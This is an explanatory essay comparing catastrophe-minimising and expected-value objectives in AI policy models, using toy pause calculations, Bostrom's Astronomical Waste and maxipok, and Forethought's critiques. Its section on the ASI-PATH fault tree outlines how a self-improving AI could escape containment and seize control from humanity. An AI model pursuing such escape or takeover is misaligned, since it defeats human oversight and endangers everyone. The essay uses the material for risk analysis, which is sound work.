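# Catastrophe probability versus expected value as the objective in AI policy models

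## What does an AI policy model optimise, and where is that choice made?

An AI policy model is a formal comparison of the things a government or a company could do as artificial intelligence grows more powerful. It might compare launching a new system this year with pausing for a decade, or a small budget for safety research with a large one. The modeller estimates how likely each option is to end well or badly, and gives every outcome a score so that the options can be compared. Modellers have chosen different scores. Some record only whether a catastrophe happens. Others subtract forgone benefits, meaning the lives, health and income that people lose because a technology arrives later or never. Others give less weight to benefits that come late, or add the welfare of people not yet born. Because their scores differ, two modellers who agree on every probability can still give opposite advice.

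### A small influence diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Decision nodes represent choices, chance nodes represent uncertain events, and a value node scores each outcome. Arrows run from each node to the nodes that depend on it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal definition. It starts from a Bayesian network, which is a graph of random variables with no loops. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables with arrows into it, and multiplying those conditional probabilities together gives the probability of any complete outcome. To turn the network into an influence diagram, the modeller sorts the variables into decisions, chance variables and utilities, and leaves the decisions without probabilities. A policy π fills that gap by fixing how the agent decides. The optimal policy is the one with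 the highest expected utility:

π* = arg max E[U | π]

Expected utility is an expected value, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values. The definition doesn't restrict what the utility function U contains.

This toy case uses invented numbers. A government can launch a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans in all respects) now or after a ten-year pause. One chance node is whether alignment succeeds, meaning that the system pursues the goals its makers intended. The probability of success is 80% for a launch today and 90% after ten more years of research. The other chance node is whether an unrelated disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation during the pause. The background hazard, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than the launch, is 0.3%, or about 3% over the decade. The case also assumes that an aligned superintelligence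 would prevent such disasters once it is running, so launching now reduces this risk to zero.

The model computes the probability of each path through the diagram by multiplying the probabilities along it, then looks up the path's score. The last two columns below show two different value nodes for the same problem.

| Choice | What happens | Probability | Score: catastrophe only | Score: value out of 100 |
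|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | Alignment succeeds | 0.80 | 1 | 100 |
| Launch now | Alignment fails | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | Another disaster strikes | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | No disaster, alignment succeeds | 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873 | 1 | 85 |
| Pause | No disaster, alignment fails | 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.097 | 0 | 0 |

For each choice, the model multiplies each outcome's probability by its score and adds the results. With the first value node, launching now has an expected score of 0.80 and pausing has 0.873, so the recommendation is to pause. The second value node subtracts 15 points from a good future that arrives ten years late, to account for the people who died or stayed ill in the meantime. Launching now then has an expected score of 80 and pausing has 0.873 × 85, or about 74, so the recommendation is to launch.

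The probabilities are the same in both columns. A reversal is a change of recommendation caused by the objective alone. Whether one occurs depends on how the loss from waiting compares with the safety gained by waiting.

When the two versions are drawn as graphs, only the second needs an arrow from the decision to the value node, because delay itself lowers the value even when everything goes well. In the first, pausing matters only through its effect on the two chance nodes.

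### The value node that takes only 0 and 1

It is natural to describe the first column as minimising risk and the second as maximising expected value. The description is misleading, because both columns are expected-value calculations. Under the catastrophe-minimising objective, which scores 0 if catastrophe happens and 1 if it does not, the expected value of a policy is

1 × P(no catastrophe) + 0 × P(catastrophe) = 1 − P(catastrophe)

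and whatever makes this largest makes the probability of catastrophe smallest.

Replacing the scores 0 and 1 with other numbers does not change the ranking of policies. If survival scores *a* and catastrophe scores a lower number *b*, the expected value is *b* + (*a* − *b*) × P(no catastrophe), which always increases with P(no catastrophe). The objective is distinctive because it has only two levels, with the dividing line at catastrophe.

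An objection to minimising catastrophe therefore has to be about what the value node leaves out, since minimising catastrophe still maximises expected value. If catastrophe scores zero, a policy's expected value is the probability of no catastrophe multiplied by the value given survival, which is how good the future is expected to be if no catastrophe happens. The 0-or-1 node sets value given survival to 1 for every policy. A cure for cancer in the year of the launch then scores the same as that cure thirty years later, and a rich surviving world scores the same as a poor one. The node also leaves out any losses the pause itself causes, and it gives all catastrophes the same score, however different they are for the people in them.

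The modeller may have good reasons for leaving these things out, for instance that nobody can estimate them. Leaving them out is still a judgement about value, even if the word "value" appears nowhere in the model.

### Which outcomes count as catastrophe, and what the others are worth

A two-level value node needs a threshold, and the literature offers more than one. The strictest is extinction, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. A pandemic that left a few thousand survivors on remote islands would not qualify unless those survivors later died out.

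An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of that definition follows common usage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a permanent dystopian society as an example. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the non-extinction cases into irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity may live in material comfort but loses any meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way to regain it.

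The score depends on where the model draws the line. Suppose AI systems take every important decision for ever and people live pleasantly as their dependants. This world scores 1 on a node that tests for extinction and 0 on a node that tests for existential catastrophe. If instead a war kills half of humanity and the survivors recover within two centuries, the world scores 1 on both nodes, the same as if the war had never happened.

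The remaining definitions concern how much a surviving world is worth, so they have no effect on a 0-or-1 node.

Discounting reduces the weight of later benefits by a fixed percentage each year, called the discount rate. At 3%, a life saved fifty years from now counts for about 0.23 of a life saved today, and at 1% it counts for about 0.61.

On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count. Suppose a pause in AI development would delay a dementia treatment by thirty years but lower the risk of extinction. The loss to a seventy-year-old who will miss the treatment counts, as does the lower risk to everyone now alive, but the interests of a child who might be born in 2100 do not. On the impersonal view, the welfare of people who may exist later also counts, so extinction is worse because it prevents all later generations from existing. Longtermist weighting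 is a strong form of the impersonal view. It gives future generations close to full weight, and because there could be so many of them, the long-run future dominates the total.

### ASI-PATH, a model with a top event and no value node

An early graphical model of AI catastrophe shows how a model can have an objective that nobody stated. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents ASI-PATH, a model built around a fault tree. It maps how a self-improving AI could seize control from humanity and then do terrible damage.

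A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR gates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers developed the method for nuclear power, where a typical top event is damage to the reactor core. Such a tree doesn't include the value of the electricity, and it doesn't need to, because the engineer is asking how the reactor might fail and someone else decides whether to have one. In AI policy, the questions of how a system might fail and whether to have it tend to come up together.

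The top event of ASI-PATH is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Humans build a "seed" AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum gave none of these a probability. To see how the tree would work with numbers, suppose the conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding. The top event would then have a probability of 0.7 to the sixth power, about 12%, and any measure that halved one condition would halve the total. (These figures are again only an illustration.)

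The model represents interventions as decision nodes with arrows into the lower branches. Review boards that vet risky research affect each route to a seed AI and can also require containment. Enhancing human abilities helps people keep up with an AI that improves gradually. Confinement and policing by other AIs affect whether a superintelligence escapes its restraints, and encouraging safety research affects the many ways of getting its goals wrong.

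The model has no value node. Barrett and Baum describe influence diagrams as Bayesian networks with decision nodes added, and their figures contain only decisions, random variables and logic gates. Anyone who filled in the probabilities could compare interventions only by the probability of the top event, and so would in effect be using the 0-or-1 objective.

The two authors point out that requiring a mathematical proof of safety before launch could delay the launch. They also say that an earlier seed AI might improve itself more slowly and be easier to contain, but would leave less time to design it safely. Because the tree measures only the probability of catastrophe, these effects matter only if they change that probability, and the delay itself does not count as a loss.

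The paper is "intentionally mute" on what qualifies as a major global catastrophe, which it calls a thorny moral issue involving the value of distant future generations and perhaps the moral worth of the AI itself. The one exception is that the model does not count an AI with the power to dominate the world as a catastrophe in itself, even though humanity would have lost control of its destiny. The paper calls this position contestable and does not endorse it. It also says that a positive event on a global scale "could be similarly important", partly because a good superintelligence could help with other global risks, and that changing one node to "ASI actions are safe" would adapt much of the tree to good outcomes.

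In their view, settling the moral issues would change how one judges a particular AI but not the model itself. That seems right about the tree's structure, but it no longer holds when someone uses the tree to choose between interventions, because the choice depends on what the top event includes and whether the good branch is given any weight.

### How other AI risk models end

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built a much larger model of the same subject. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes software that can take in probability estimates and support planning or decisions. The main outputs are failure modes. According to *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, these are states from which existential catastrophe is very likely, and the project did not model the catastrophe itself in detail. MTAIR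 therefore stops one step before a catastrophe node, but this makes little difference for policy. One of its failure modes, "Extreme Moloch", covers worlds in which competition between people destroys most of what they value, so the definition of the event itself includes a judgement about value.

Similarly, models that build on Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI treat a largely moral claim as a probability. The argument is a chain of premises, each with a probability, and the last is that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the argument into a probabilistic model, partly to help estimate the value of policies that reduce the risk. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to convert written arguments, including Carlsmith's,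 into Bayesian networks for comparing policies. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes the chain in that work as running from capabilities through deployment decisions to catastrophic outcomes.

Newer Bayesian networks for cyber risk have different final nodes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks that end in a risk-threshold node, with states such as "low" or "intolerable", though its worked example ends in whether an employee opens a malicious email. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack into expected economic damage per year. Because damage can take many values, a large loss counts for more than a small one in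 this expected value, which covers only harm.

After a workshop with 22 experts, the *Open Problems* review found no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk, whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or influence diagrams. Of these, only influence diagrams have a standard way to represent value. A team that picks another format for technical reasons may never discuss what the model should optimise.

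Models that compare pauses directly must choose something to optimise or report. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a search for the pause start time that gives the lowest global probability of catastrophe, which is an example of the 0-or-1 objective. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) scores welfare as well as existential risk, so its calculation gives a good future with AI a value of its own. It still concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, so including welfare in the objective does not necessarily favour faster AI development.

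In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) reports catastrophe risk and the value of AI services separately, without converting one into the other. The paper compares a policy of doing safety research first with development at full speed. In the calibrated scenario, the cautious policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed, and customers give up 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which Barrett and Baum chose not to count. With a gap of 67 percentage points, few readers will feel they need to convert risk into service value to compare the policies, but they would need to do so to judge a policy that cut the risk from 8% to 7% with the same loss to customers.

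## When do the two objectives rank policies differently?

In the toy case of the ten-year pause, waiting raised the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 87.3% but had a lower expected value than not waiting, because the modeller subtracted 15 points for the delay from the 100 points assigned to a good outcome. If the modeller had subtracted 5 points, the pause would have had the higher expected value, at 0.873 × 95, or about 83, against 80. The recommendation changes at a deduction of about 8.4 points.

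### The most that safety can cost

Let P be the probability that a policy avoids catastrophe, and K the expected value if it does. If catastrophe is worth zero, the policy's expected value is P × K.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, uses the same product in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), but calls P Surviving and K Flourishing. A future run by a misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing, so the paper counts a future as a catastrophe if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is about the best that could feasibly happen. P × K is therefore a close approximation of expected value.

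Now compare a safer policy x with a baseline b. The safer policy has the higher expected value when

PxKx > PbKb

Dividing both sides by PxKb gives

Kx / Kb > Pb / Px

The left side is the share of K that the safer policy preserves. The policy therefore raises expected value as long as it reduces K by less than the fraction 1 − Pb/Px. If the reduction is larger, a planner who maximises expected value rejects the policy, while a planner who minimises the probability of catastrophe still accepts it because Px is larger than Pb. In the toy case, the limit was 1 − 0.80/0.873, or 8.4%, and the pause reduced K by 15%.

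The limit depends on where the risk starts as well as on how far it falls:

| Risk under the baseline | Risk under the safer policy | Largest loss of K worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 9.1% |
| 75% | 8% | 72.8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 7% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.0% |

Three of these rows show a one-percentage-point cut in risk. When the baseline risk is 90%, that cut raises the chance of survival from 10% to 11%, which increases the expected value from survival by a tenth. When the baseline risk is 1%, it raises the chance from 99% to 100%, which increases the expected value by only about a hundredth. So for a given reduction in K, the two objectives are more likely to rank a policy that makes a small cut in risk differently when the baseline risk is low than when it is high. Someone who expects disaster can often ignore the choice of objective, but it matters to someone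 who puts the risk at a few per cent.

The second row uses the risks from Gan's comparison of full speed with a cautious policy. If survival were worth only five years of AI services, the cautious policy would pass easily, since it gives up 13% of those services. A policy that gave up the same share but cut the risk only from 8% to 7% would fail by a wide margin.

How many years of services the modeller counts can also change which policy ranks higher. Gan's cautious policy gives up all of the service value of the first two years, because the lab spends that time on safety research and on catching up. If K covered only those two years, a planner would calculate a loss of 100%, above even the 72.8% limit, and would prefer full speed with its 75% risk, a choice few people would endorse.

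*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely*, a LessWrong post, makes the general point that the probability of survival is a good proxy for expected value only if value given survival doesn't vary much between the options. The inequality shows that the proxy works as long as the proportional loss in K stays below a limit set by the change in P, so a 2% difference in K can be harmless in one comparison and decisive in another.

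### Two parts of a policy's impact

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, divides the difference between a policy and its baseline into two parts:

PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Multiplying out the right side confirms this, since the PxKb terms cancel. The existential impact, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The trajectory impact, Px(Kx − Kb), is the value that comes from changing how good a surviving world is. A planner who minimises the probability of catastrophe responds only to the existential impact. The two objectives rank the policy and the baseline in opposite orders only if the trajectory impact has the opposite sign to the existential impact and is larger in size.

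In one example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

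If the future without a world government has a value of 100 provided humanity survives, then forming one has an existential impact of (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and a trajectory impact of 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. The expected value is 95 with the world government and 99 without it. The policy would break even if it lowered the value of the future by 1%, but it lowers it by 5%. If the initial extinction risk had been 5%, the two options would have had the same expected value.

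MacAskill and Assadi use the example against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Maxipok therefore favours the world government. A deeper defence of the principle would depend on likely futures being close to all-or-nothing in value. A reader replying to *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, makes the simpler complaint that Maxipok is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives. Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb.

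That is a fair defence of a rule that people apply with judgement, but it helps a modeller less. A person can set the rule aside when the world government looks like an exception, whereas a formal model applies its value node to every policy it compares. With a 0-or-1 node, the model ranks the world government first even if that government would halve the value of the future.

The two-part split also has the problem that a policy can lower K without making any world worse. K is an average over the worlds that survive, so it falls when a policy saves worlds of below-average value. An example in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* illustrates this, although the paper uses it for a related point. In the example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world would achieve 19% of the best feasible value and has a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the badly run world would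 achieve only 1% and has a 38% risk. There is therefore a 95% chance that an averted catastrophe would have happened in the badly run world, so the average rescued future achieves only 1.9% of the best feasible value.

A policy that removes all the risk raises P from 0.80 to 1 but lowers K from about 12.0% to 10%, because most of the worlds that survive without the policy are well run. The split gives an existential impact of 0.20 × 12.0, or about 2.4 points, and a trajectory impact of about −2.0, so the net gain is 0.4 points. The trajectory impact is negative even though every world is at least as good as before. A modeller who only multiplied the extra survival by the old K would put the gain at 2.4 points instead of 0.4.

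### One pause under five value nodes

How much value a pause loses depends on what the modeller counts. Suppose a three-year pause lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch from 20% to 15%, nothing else about the launch changes, and a catastrophe kills everyone at once. The limit from the table is then 5.9%.

For the lives of people who already exist, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has a formula that adds the years people can expect to live before the launch to those they can expect after it. His figures for remaining life expectancy are 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, on the assumption that it brings rejuvenation medicine. For a pause of t years followed by a launch with risk p, the expected life-years per person are

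E = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) × 1/m₁

Here m₀ is the background hazard, an individual's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes before the launch (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1/1,400). The first term is the expected number of years a person lives during the pause. The second is the chance of surviving the pause, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the life expectancy after a success. Adding ρ to both m₀ and m₁ discounts later years at a rate ρ.

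Five value nodes then give these scores:

| What the value node counts | Launch now | Pause three years | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether catastrophe is avoided | 0.80 | 0.85 | Pause |
| Life-years of existing people, undiscounted | 1,120 | 1,107 | Launch |
| The same life-years, discounted at 3% | 26.0 | 26.2 | Pause |
| The same at 3%, with life after launch twice as good | 52.1 | 49.7 | Launch |
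| A million-year future at full weight | 800,000 | 849,997 | Pause |

The recommendation changes four times on the way down, while the risks stay at 20% and 15% throughout.

In undiscounted life-years, launching now gives 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120. With the pause, people live an average of 2.89 years while they wait, and 92.8% are still alive at the end. The total is 2.89 + 0.928 × 0.85 × 1,400, or about 1,107.

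The pause gives fewer expected years of life because 7.2% of people die during it. The safer launch adds 5% of 1,400 years, or 70 years per person, but the deaths subtract 86, since each person who dies waiting loses an 85% chance of living another 1,400 years. The pause adds only 2.89 years of ordinary life, which leaves it 13 years behind.

At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years after a success are worth 32.6 years today, because 1/(1/1,400 + 0.03) = 32.6. Launching now is worth 0.80 × 32.6, or 26.0. The pause is worth 26.2, slightly more than launching now: 2.77 for the waiting period plus 0.848 × 0.85 × 32.6, or 23.5, for what follows. The factor 0.848 accounts for the chance of dying during the three-year pause and the discount for the later start.

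The safer launch now adds 1.6 and the delay takes away 4.2, so the pause is 2.6 behind before counting the waiting period. But the 2.8 years of ordinary life during the wait are no longer trivial next to 32.6, and they are just enough to put the pause ahead. The ranking switches at a discount rate of about 1.8%. Bostrom's paper uses 1.5% as its low rate and 3% as its medium rate, so moving from one to the other would reverse the ranking here.

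If each year after a success is worth two ordinary years, launching now scores 52.1 and the pause scores 2.77 + 46.93 = 49.7. Doubling the quality of life after launch doubles the pause's deficit there from 2.6 to 5.2, while the years of waiting still add only 2.8. An improvement of a little over 7% is enough for launching now to score higher, and that is a small improvement to expect from a technology that is supposed to cure all diseases. I would put little trust in a recommendation that such a small change can reverse.

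Bostrom reports that, across his models, a higher discount rate always favours a later launch when life after launch is no better than life before it. When life after launch is much better, a higher rate favours an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. In the doubled-quality case, the pause trails by 1.3% with no discounting and by 4.6% at a rate of 3%.

Discounting gives more weight to whatever comes first. In the pure life-years case, the danger comes before the long life, so impatient people are more cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a case with the opposite order, in which AI speeds up growth at once and humanity dies out at a known later date. In that case, a patient planner is more cautious and accepts the faster growth only if extinction is further away than an impatient planner would require.

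Suppose that civilisation would last a million years from today if the launch succeeded, that each year after the launch counts equally, and that new people replace those who die. Launching now is worth 0.80 × 1,000,000 = 800,000. Pausing removes only three of the million years, so it is worth 0.85 × 999,997, or about 849,997, leaving out the small value of the three years of waiting. The deaths that made pausing worse than launching in the second row still happen, but they no longer reduce the total, because other people live the later years.

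On the same assumptions, the pause still ranks higher if the future is much shorter, as long as civilisation would last more than 51 years. The result is more vulnerable to the example's assumption that civilisation faces no background hazard. If something other than AI had more than about a 2% chance each year of destroying civilisation, and a successful launch would have removed that danger, launching now would rank higher here too.

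### Where the simple test goes wrong

The rule that a safer policy may reduce K by at most 5.9% fails in the third row of the table. At a 3% discount rate, value given survival is 32.6 if the launch happens now and 30.4 if it happens after the pause. The loss is 6.7%, so launching now is better under the rule, but the full calculation ranks waiting higher.

In the test, catastrophe has a value of zero. But people who are already alive would get three more years if it came in three years instead of today. Those years are worth 2.77 after discounting, and there is a 15% chance that they are all people get, so counting them adds 0.4 to the value of the pause. This puts the pause ahead, since it was only 0.2 behind without them.

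A more general version gives catastrophe its own value, C, under each policy. The safer policy is then better when

PxKx + (1 − Px)Cx > PbKb + (1 − Pb)Cb

In most of the comparisons above, the extra terms are too small to affect the ranking. They matter when the policies' scores are close, and when the value assigned to catastrophe is far from zero, whether positive or negative.

### Policies that cannot reverse

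If a policy lowers the risk without lowering K, neither part of its impact can be negative, and the two objectives agree. A safety test that catches dangerous systems without delaying the launch meets this condition, provided that nobody has to give up anything of value for it. The objectives can also agree when K falls. In the Forethought example, K fell, but the policy was still an improvement because it moved the rescued worlds from catastrophe to something better and harmed none of the others.

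A reversal therefore requires that a policy make somebody worse off in a world that survives. A pause clearly does this to existing people, who wait longer for the benefits of AI. Over the long run, it could raise or lower K. MacAskill and Assadi list international agreements on AI regulation or limits on computing power among the ways to improve the future, because a later arrival of advanced AI would give humanity more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. If they are right, a pause raises both P and K, and anyone who gives the long run most of the weight has two reasons to support it.

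Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could instead make the long-term future worse. Enforcing it might require strong controls that push society toward totalitarianism, or a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. In the million-year row, the pause fails if it lowers the value of the whole future by more than 5.9%. So a planner who cares almost entirely about future generations could still reject the pause, for the same reason they could reject the world government.

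The ranking also depends on how the modeller classifies a permanent ban. If the model counts the ban as an existential catastrophe, the ban lowers P, and a planner who minimises the probability of existential catastrophe will take it into account. If the model counts only extinction as a catastrophe, the ban lowers K instead, and a planner who minimises the probability of extinction will ignore that loss.

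Some policies, such as distributing the gains from AI more fairly, change K but not the risk. Under the 0-or-1 node they only tie with doing nothing, so they do not produce a reversal either.

### When catastrophe is worse than zero

Suppose first that catastrophe has the same value C under both policies. The largest loss of K worth accepting, in units of value, becomes

(1 − Pb/Px) × (Kb − C)

A negative C makes the bracket larger, so the planner will give up more for safety. In the world-government case, the most the planner will give up is 1% of 100 − C, which equals the actual loss of 5 when C is −400. Someone who thinks extinction is four times as bad as a normal future is good should therefore be indifferent, and anyone who thinks it is worse than that should support the world government. The three-year pause was 13 life-years per person behind without discounting, and it cuts the risk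 by five percentage points, so it breaks even if the catastrophe carries an extra penalty of about 262 life-years per person.

As C becomes more negative, differences in K matter less, and the expected-value ranking approaches the ranking by catastrophe probability. A positive C has the opposite effect. If a world run by misaligned AI were worth half as much as a good human future, the 5.9% limit in the pause example would fall to 2.9%.

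All this assumes that surviving is good on average. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* states this assumption openly. If K were below zero and catastrophe were worth zero, each increase in the chance of survival would lower expected value, and the two objectives would rank policies that changed only the risk in opposite orders.

A reversal can also occur with no change in K when some catastrophes are worse than others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) defines an s-risk as the risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of trillions of artificial minds doing computational work in terrible conditions. A 0-or-1 node assigns zero to both extinction and these futures, even though extinction ends experience and these futures would contain vast suffering.

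The decision model in *Conflicting Effects of Existential Risk Mitigation* assigns a positive value to a world that avoids both extinction and astronomical suffering, zero to extinction, and a negative value of much greater size to astronomical suffering. In an example with invented values and probabilities, the good world is worth 1 and the suffering world −100. The baseline has a 10% risk of extinction and no risk of astronomical suffering, so its expected value is 0.90. A policy halves the risk of extinction to 5% but adds a 0.1% chance of astronomical suffering. This lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5.1%, so a planner who minimises that risk accepts the policy. But the policy's expected value is 0.949 − 0.1, or 0.849, so a planner who maximises expected value prefers the baseline. With these values, a chance of astronomical suffering of about 1 in 2,000 is enough to cancel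 the benefit of halving the risk of extinction.

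## Why would anyone minimise the probability of catastrophe alone?

The best-known argument for minimising the probability of catastrophe starts from expected value. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how fast technology should advance according to a standard utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible. He concluded that a utilitarian should care about safety and hardly at all about speed, because the future could be so long that no realistic delay matters much.

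### Ten million years for one percentage point

The argument begins with the number of possible lives lost by delaying space settlement. An advanced civilisation could spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. A century's delay in settling those stars therefore means the loss of about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. This estimate is conservative, because if computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

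Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner, even though, on these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades of delay that people today could cause would lose only a little of the time in which people could live among those stars. An existential catastrophe would lose all of it. He therefore considers a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

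The figure is easy to check. Suppose civilisation has a window of T equally good years, and a probability P of surviving to use it. Waiting d years leaves T − d of them. If waiting also raises the probability of survival by one percentage point, the two options are equally good when

(P + 0.01)(T − d) = P × T, so d = 0.01 × T / (P + 0.01)

If the future would last one billion years (T) and the chance of surviving to enjoy it is 99% (P), the longest delay worth accepting to raise that chance by one percentage point (d) is exactly 10 million years. The figure is larger if the future is longer or survival is less certain. At a P of 50%, it is 19.6 million years. With the original values, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one in 100 million.

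These results depend almost entirely on T. If civilisation had only a thousand years ahead of it, one percentage point would be worth about ten years of delay. Discounting has a similar effect. For an endless future discounted at 1% a year, a percentage point is worth about one year of delay, and at 3% about four months. Bostrom says his conclusion allows for some discounting, but the rate has to be about 0.01% or lower for a percentage point to be worth a century of delay.

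For standard utilitarians, Bostrom writes, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" Minimising risk is here a shorthand for maximising expected utility, and it works only for someone who accepts longtermist weighting. Bostrom makes an exception for people who hold the person-affecting view, who have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those now alive will die of old age before technology can save them. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence works through that case and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

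The 2003 argument compares risk with delay and leaves out every other lasting change. By the same arithmetic, those changes matter enormously too. With a billion years ahead, a permanent 1% fall in each year's value is as large a loss as 10 million years of delay, so it cancels the benefit of the one-point cut in risk. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves concludes more cautiously that the stakes are so high that reducing existential risk should plausibly be one of our top priorities, which leaves room for others.

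### Maxipok and the all-or-nothing future

In 2013 Bostrom restated the advice to minimise existential risk as maxipok, the rule of thumb that MacAskill and Assadi criticise with their world-government example. In a reply to a critic that year, which Forethought's paper quotes, he said the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

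MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They define it to mean that the future has a large probability of being close to zero in value, a large probability of being around some high value, and little probability of being in between. No action can move the future outside these two clusters. Maxipok then follows if people can meaningfully change the chance of landing in the bad cluster, and if differences in value within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between them.

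The less a policy changes the risk of catastrophe, the closer in value the surviving futures have to be for maxipok to give the right answer. Suppose every surviving future is worth between 95 and 100, so that no policy can lower value given survival by more than 5%. If survival has an 80% chance under the baseline, any policy that raises it above 84.2% must have a higher expected value than the baseline, whatever its other effects. The strong world government leaves civilisation at 95, within this range, but has a lower expected value than the baseline because it adds only one percentage point to the chance of survival.

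The case for Dichotomy therefore needs a reason why nearly all surviving futures would be about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi consider three.

The convergence argument is that any society above some threshold may keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the optimal track over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve roughly 90%.

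The main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so that their goals don't change. That future could be anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wants.

A better argument for convergence comes from economics. Suppose people's satisfaction from their own consumption levels off as they get richer, while their satisfaction from doing good keeps rising in proportion to what they spend on it. As an invented example, let a person's utility be 100 × ln(x) + 0.001 × y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. Someone with a billion units of wealth would keep 100,000 and spend the other 99.99% on moral goods, even though their moral motive is very weak. In a rich enough future, almost all resources would then go to moral ends.

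The objection is that these ends may be the wrong ones. People might spend the surplus building ever more temples to their god. Some selfish desires don't level off either, such as the wish to live as long as possible. And if many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for wealth has no limit.

A commenter in the forum discussion of the paper replied that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would pool their evidence, come to similar views and build similar futures. The commenter accepted that shared evidence wouldn't unite people with fixed causes, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. Whether societies converge therefore depends on which kind of person holds power, and nobody knows that in advance.

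Dichotomy could also hold if the value of a future has an upper limit and most surviving societies would come close to it. On one such theory, the value of a future is f(total well-being), where f always rises but never passes an upper bound. If f is the hyperbolic tangent scaled to a maximum of 100, a total well-being of 3 scores 99.5, and doubling it to 6 adds less than half a point.

Minimising the probability of catastrophe alone has some intuitive appeal. In one possible future, a hundred billion free, healthy and wonderfully happy people live on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Few people would trade a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

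But the ceiling must be low enough that most surviving futures come near it, and high enough that the present world is not already near it. If the present world were, little would be lost if the future never came. The theory also makes the value of an action today depend on how many happy beings exist elsewhere in the universe, which seems irrelevant.

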